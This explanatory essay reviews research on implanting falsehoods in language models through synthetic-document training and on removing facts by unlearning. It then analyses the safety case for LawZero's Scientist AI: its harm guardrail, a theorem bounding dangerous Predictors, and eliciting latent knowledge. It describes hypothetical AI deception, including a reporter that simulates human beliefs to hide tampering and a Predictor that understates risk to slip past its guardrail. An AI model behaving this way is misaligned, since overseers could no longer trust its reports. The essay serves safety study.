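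Ten facts are only 1.4% of the 700, although families are an unusually strict network in which almost every relationship follows from others. The unlearning methods removed far more than necessary. Wu and colleagues tried four methods on four models, with 55 target facts. No method, on any model, could remove at least 80% of a minimal set while keeping at least 80% of everything else. Methods that removed that much of a set kept, at best, an average of 77% of the other facts, losing roughly 160. On the two larger models, one of the better methods kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

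None of the 48 rules applies to biographical facts, so by this definition each of these facts can be removed without removing any others. They aren't completely isolated, though, because Wu and colleagues usually gave a child the same birthplace as a parent. A model that had forgotten where a child was born could still make a good guess from the parent's birthplace, but a test based on strict deduction would not detect this.

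Forgetting a fact is also easier than lying about it in one respect. Both require you to break every argument that leads to the fact, but a lie also requires a replacement that fits the rest of the family, instead of a blank answer. If someone else is Wyatt's mother, she needs a relationship with Xavier, and her parents gain a grandchild.

### Implanting a falsehood

By 2025, researchers had a more thorough way to implant a false fact than editing a few weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all presented the same falsehood as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents. They repeated this for 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in four groups:

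| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia gave up its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself using methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They then tested whether each falsehood affected answers that did not mention it. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The implanted facts generally carried over to tasks like these, though less reliably for the egregious errors. The false law of gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely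 astronomers are to find planets around other stars. By contrast, a leading method of direct editing mostly failed to produce such changes.

How far a falsehood spread depended on the training documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on rewordings of a single description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on indirect ones, even though the falsehood and its logical connections were the same. The varied documents may also have taught some of the consequences directly. They were generated from a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood is true, including its likely implications. Slocum and colleagues did this partly to settle questions such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.

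Even when a falsehood spread in this way, the model was not always consistent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. More plausible falsehoods usually persisted through such tests, and also persisted through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. With six falsehoods implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens barely changed how often it gave the false answer.

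The training also changed answers in ways that don't follow logically from the falsehood, such as adding a mention of cake temperatures to an answer about something else. Slocum and colleagues normally include web documents in the training and put a marker before each invented document, which made such mentions less common. When they left out both, the models sometimes brought up the implanted topic in response to distantly related questions. Some models also named the topic when asked what they had recently been trained to believe, about equally often whether the question called that belief true or false. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to training on a narrow range of text, which biases the models towards that text even in unrelated contexts.

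*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests an approach that takes fewer resources. The method trains a model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a marked part of the prompt each time, so the model learns to accept whatever appears there. This works better than putting a falsehood in an ordinary model's prompt. But the model gives up the falsehood under sustained challenge more readily than one trained on 10,000 documents about that falsehood alone.

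### Whether connected facts are harder to falsify

The egregious falsehoods in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, which contradict much other knowledge, were the hardest to implant. They also needed more varied evidence. Training on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, for the same number of steps, cut belief in one egregious falsehood from 80% to 50% but only slightly reduced belief in the more plausible ones. The probability that the original model gave to a falsehood accounted for about 60% of the variation in implanting success on most of the tests.

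That predictor measures plausibility, though, not the number of connections. The correct law of gravity is connected to many other facts, but it also appears in many textbooks, and that repetition alone might make it hard to change in a model. The normal temperature for baking a cake also appears in many recipes, but far fewer facts depend on it. These experiments can't separate the effect of repetition from that of connection.

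RippleEdits comes closer to separating them, because Wikidata records far more facts about its popular subjects than about its random ones. On the four models whose weights Cohen and colleagues edited, 69% to 80% of edits to random subjects passed their checks, compared with 72% to 83% for popular subjects. These figures may partly reflect which questions the models could answer beforehand, but they give no sign that a fact about a well-connected subject is harder to change.

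With ROME on the model GPT-J, however, answers that followed logically from the edit were correct 54% of the time for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on popular subjects. So in these models, connections between facts may make a falsehood harder to keep consistent without making it harder to introduce.

The results therefore support the claim about isolated facts better than the claim about connected ones. Plausible falsehoods about particular events were easy to implant. Slocum and colleagues tried to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements by a smaller model's internal representations, and failed for every event after the training cut-off and for three of the five before it. But in these experiments, changing a densely connected fact never produced anything close to a near-total rewrite. The models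 given false laws of gravity or new universities kept many of their old answers and became inconsistent.

A fairer test would use pairs of falsehoods that differ in how many other facts strongly depend on them. The model should assign equal probability to both falsehoods in a pair beforehand, and its training text should contradict them equally often. Hase and colleagues' artificial world would suit this test because the experimenter controls how often each fact appears and what depends on it, and can calculate how much every other answer should change.

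## What spread implies for the safety case for a goalless predictor

The language models in those experiments learned by continuing human text. The Scientist AI, which is being built by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, would instead start with random weights and train on records that separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proved theorem goes in as a fact. Most other text goes in as a report that somebody said something, and the system estimates whether what they said is true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Such a system would learn about the people making the claims without necessarily concluding that the Earth is flat.

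The Explainer proposes statements that might explain whatever a query is about, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one. Ordinary code called the Scaffold then determines what to release. Before it releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, the guardrail withholds it.

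Suppose the honest probability of harm is 0.001 if the Scaffold withholds an answer and 0.02 if the Scaffold releases it. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds it. If the Predictor falsely gave 0.001 in both cases, the guardrail would let the answer through. But if the Predictor understated both log-odds by the same amount, the guardrail would still withhold the answer, because its decision depends only on the difference between them. A falsehood can therefore make the whole world look safer without changing the guardrail's decision.

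Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward or select a Predictor for what its answers bring about, a condition they call consequence-invariance. They define it by swapping futures that are equally likely given the same past, and require training to treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence which way it goes. If swapping up and down leaves a Predictor unchanged, it can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, since it would have to pull just as hard towards −10. It could still hold the number at zero, because the swap doesn't move zero. A half-trained Predictor's errors will be lopsided, so they don't expect the swap to leave it unchanged, and they require invariance only of the training.

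### The theorem

The safety argument starts with a harm that designers specify, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. These log-odds come from the honest posterior, the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would reach from the same starting estimates and data.

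The training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers lie from the honest posterior, and narrow ranges of loss divide all possible Predictors into bands. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

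Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed R_shell times C_bad. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

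The theorem assumes that one finite C_bad holds for all bands and all steps, and that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. The wider safety case also needs the honest posterior to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, since many small, acceptable increases in risk could add up. Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. This search could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't confirm it.

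Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can still use a weaker result that doesn't depend on it. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior and inherits its safety. The theorem adds protection against dangerous Predictors that might arise earlier in training.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users to illustrate why R_shell might be small. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call this argument a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

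### Directions on a sphere

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues make the argument for rarity more precise using two quantities. The first, m_H, is the number of independent deviations from the honest answers that must occur together to cause the harm. The second, d_B, is the effective dimension of a loss band, meaning the number of independent ways its Predictors can differ. They take d_B to be roughly the number of possible queries, and so astronomically large.

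In the simplest case, the Predictors in a band are spread evenly over a sphere centred on the honest answers. All are equally far from honesty and differ only in direction. A Predictor's danger score is the share of its squared error that falls in the m_H harmful directions, which averages m_H/d_B. Lemma B.5 gives the following upper limit on the share of Predictors with a score of at least v:

exp[−(d_B/2) × D(v ‖ m_H/d_B)], where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

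With d_B = 1,000, m_H = 10 and v = 0.1, D is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.144. The formula then gives about 4 in 10³².

That figure can't be a correct upper limit, because an exact calculation for the same sphere gives a share of about 6 in 10¹⁸, which is far above it. The printed formula has the two arguments of D in the wrong order. The standard bound for this distribution uses D(m_H/d_B ‖ v), which gives about 3 in 10¹⁶. The error doesn't affect Theorem 5.26, and a danger this rare would be negligible on any of these figures.

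| d_B | m_H | Average score | Limit as printed | Corrected limit | Exact share scoring at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 4 in 10³² | 3 in 10¹⁶ | 6 in 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | none | none | 0.45 |

Raising m_H to 90 without raising the required danger score makes the limit almost useless. More of the sphere's directions then count as harmful, so an ordinary Predictor already scores 0.09, just below the required 0.1. A harm that takes more errors is rarer only if the required score also rises. If the 90 harmful directions had to contain 90% of the squared error instead of 10%, the share would fall below 1 in 10³⁹¹. The appendix treats the required score as a separate quantity, so a large m_H alone is not evidence of safety.

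The full bound also multiplies the result by the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of that number to grow at most linearly with m_H. The bound has two more factors, one for random starting weights that favour dangerous Predictors and one for training that happens to favour them.

### One false premise, many false answers

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes serious harm as requiring coordinated dishonesty across "many separate answers". But entangled answers aren't separate, so all 10,000 of the chatbot guardrail's errors could follow from one false belief, such as that users who stop mentioning their distress have recovered. The table extends the paper's heuristic to this case and keeps its illustrative figure of 1% for each independent error.

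| Source of the 10,000 errors | Independent errors | Share of Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| A separate mistake at every turn | 10,000 | 10^−20,000 |
| One false belief about each user | 100 | 10^−200 |
| One false belief about users in general | 1 | 10^−2 |

The reach is the same in every row, but a large reach need not mean a large m_H, because m_H counts only independent deviations and could be as low as 1. Likewise, a false premise diverges from the honest probabilities by the same amount no matter how many answers follow from it.

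For a single premise (m_H = 1) and d_B = 1,000, the sphere gives only about 1 Predictor in 10²⁴ a score of at least 0.1, because the premise is one direction among a thousand and Predictors have no special tendency to err in it. The heuristic gives 1 in 100 because it assumes that a false premise is as common as any other single error. Which figure is closer depends on how often a network's errors follow the pattern a false premise would produce, not on how many answers the premise changes.

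Real networks probably don't spread their errors evenly over all directions. One internal estimate can affect thousands of answers, and when researchers implanted a falsehood in language models, the models' answers changed even on tasks that never mentioned it. Those models were trained on thousands of documents supporting the falsehood, and the Predictor's training should not contain such documents. Still, errors that arise together reduce the number of independent ways in which Predictors can differ. If a thousand answers vary in only a hundred independent ways, d_B is 100 and the last row of the sphere table applies. With m_H = 10, 45% of Predictors then reach the danger score.

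The paper allows for a smaller d_B when errors favour some directions, but it doesn't connect this with entanglement. The connection matters because the argument for rarity depends on variety among consistent Predictors. Entanglement makes scattered lies hard to keep consistent, but it also reduces that variety.

Bengio and colleagues reply to worries about coordinated errors that deviations across many answers tend to raise the loss, which moves a Predictor into another band. Their objective supports this because it is a weighted average of the losses on individual queries. A false premise therefore raises the loss more when it changes more answers, as it did when a training process scored a thousand alarms separately. Training that brings the loss low enough will exclude any false premise that changes many answers.

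Moving to a higher band doesn't make a Predictor harmless, and R_shell is the worst share in any band. The reply is most convincing late in training, once the Predictor has left the high bands. The falsehoods that can persist until then change few answers or change them only slightly, so the main remaining danger would come from isolated facts.

The paper also considers a Predictor that gives too much weight to the idea that a hidden malicious agent is behind the data. Many false answers could follow from this single premise, and Bengio and colleagues state that their argument covers it. If the evidence supports such an agent, the honest posterior gives a high probability to the harms it would cause, and the guardrail becomes more cautious. Otherwise, the Predictor has departed from the honest posterior and counts towards the dangerous share in its band. This brings the case within the theorem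 but doesn't show that it is rare.

Their own caveat may be the most serious difficulty. If harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss, and many Predictors differ in those directions, then typical danger scores could be far above m_H/d_B and the argument for rarity could fail.

Understating a small risk could be such an error. Under logarithmic scoring, answering 0.001 when the honest probability of harm is 0.02 raises the expected loss by about 0.04 nats. That is less than half the increase from answering 0.3 when the honest answer is 0.5, although it moves the log-odds more than three times as far. If questions like this make up 1% of the training weight, the error adds only 0.0004 nats to the average loss. Under the paper's proposal, safety questions must have some minimum weight, which would help, but the designers choose that minimum.

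### Forecasts of harm

The guardrail's questions are about the future, where no records exist yet to contradict a lie. The paper defines the past as everything that could have helped cause a record in the training data. The future is everything else, including the Predictor's own released answers and their effects.

Bengio and colleagues tie forecasts to the past by requiring every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. Suppose the guardrail must predict whether publishing a recipe for a toxic compound will lead to a poisoning next year. If the compound has poisoned people before, a model that treats it as harmless must also explain those cases some other way, and its false forecast then conflicts with records of the past. The requirement also rules out a model in which the compound stops being toxic next year.

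Spread doesn't protect every fact on which the forecast depends. A Predictor could accept that the compound is toxic and that similar recipes have led to poisonings, and still answer falsely about whether the person asking intends to poison anyone. Intentions may leave few traces, and the paper lists them among the things that data can never settle directly. A private motive was one of the original examples of an isolated fact, and here it could determine whether the system gives a dangerous answer.

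The safety case is also weak for new kinds of harm. If a mechanism has operated only a few times, there is little evidence about it, and even the unfalsified posterior may underestimate the risk. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

The shared mechanisms belong to the causal models that define the honest posterior. The trained Predictor only approximates that posterior, so it can still get one forecast wrong while explaining the past correctly. In one design the paper suggests, records train the Predictor's explanations of the past, those explanations train its forecasts, and no training signal flows back from the forecasts to the explanations. This keeps a preference for certain futures from distorting those explanations, but it also means that this training run never compares the forecasts with what later happens. Outcomes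 can enter the dataset for a later run, which might correct an error about a small, repeated harm but would come too late for a catastrophe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a model that correctly represents what is happening may not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in the vault. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have information about the tampering. The problem is how to train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to reveal that information.

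People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Training could produce a direct translator, which converts the AI's own picture of the world into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. The two give identical answers in those cases, so they have identical loss. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

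A human simulator doesn't have to coordinate its false answers one by one. Its answers about the diamond, the thief and the lock all come from the same mistaken but coherent picture, so checking whether they agree would not expose it. Answering from the wrong model is the only departure from honesty it needs, and that may make a huge number of answers false.

Harder training cases help less than one might hope. Suppose a camera has a hundred software flaws and a person secretly exploits the ninth. An observer who doesn't think of that flaw will be fooled, so training on the person's own account should favour the direct translator over a simulator of the observer. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a better simulator could imitate a very thorough human who checks all hundred flaws. It would fail only when the AI exploited something that no human understands.

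Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more doesn't solve the problem either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations. Its answers vary, but they still come from what a human would consider possible.

The Scientist AI avoids one cause of the problem. In the vault, the training labels are human answers, so imitating humans is the correct way to reproduce the labels. In the Scientist AI's data, a human statement is only evidence that someone made it, and whether it is true is a separate question. An examiner can therefore ask whether a statement is true without asking what a person would say. The Explainer must also state its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. Training penalises an argument whose stated probabilities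 don't support its conclusion.

This penalty would catch a plausible but irrelevant excuse. It would be less effective against a human simulator, whose reasons do support its conclusions, so in that case the design has to rely on evidence that the human picture can't explain. Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning of a statement such as "the diamond is in the vault" to be hard to distort, because it must fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and logical consequences across many contexts. But if nobody ever checks the vault, no record directly distinguishes the human picture from the true one, just as no record exposed the false explanation for the basement alarms until a plumber inspected the pipes.

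Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety without fully solving the problem. The 2026 paper also concedes that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. The paper's remaining defence is that a network would need a coordinated pattern of false answers to cause harm with those beliefs, so the argument again depends on how rare such patterns are.

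### Soares and other critics

Nate Soares's 2023 note for MIRI, which gave the example of hiding the Earth's shape from an AI, is about deception. If deceiving people would help an AI achieve its objectives, he sees three ways to stop it: make deception unhelpful, keep the AI from noticing that it helps, or keep the AI from acting on that knowledge. He thinks the second will fail because truths are connected, and the third because a capable system finds new ways to gain an advantage, just as it finds new ways to learn a truth. He also doubts that developers could catch the forbidden belief while it was weak, because it may emerge all at once from pieces of knowledge that look harmless on their own.

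Because truths are connected, a false premise would have to withstand everything else the Predictor learns, which gives some support to the safety case for the Scientist AI. This support is weaker after training because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Evidence in one query may overturn the premise for that answer, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next query.

The design comes closest to Soares's first option. It lets the Predictor understand deception but tries to give it no objective that deception could serve. Soares thinks making deception unhelpful is equivalent to solving the hardest form of the alignment problem. But he had in mind AIs that pursue objectives, and the note doesn't discuss a system trained to have none. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* attributes to him the broader view that training an AI to do important scientific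 research would be dangerous by default.

Other critics object to the Scientist AI plan as a whole, for reasons that don't depend on how far a falsehood spreads. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method for building one has practical and theoretical flaws. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports doubts about whether the approach would be technically sound in practice and arrive in time to matter.

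An accurate prediction can also cause harm. Suppose that if the Predictor publishes a 0.9 probability that a bank will fail, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it publishes 0.05, the bank will probably survive. Either forecast could be accurate once published. The paper leaves the choice to the Scaffold, under written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places this problem in the Scaffold and proposes a search procedure for settling on one answer. Checking for false or inconsistent answers would not reveal a harmful choice, because either answer would be honest.
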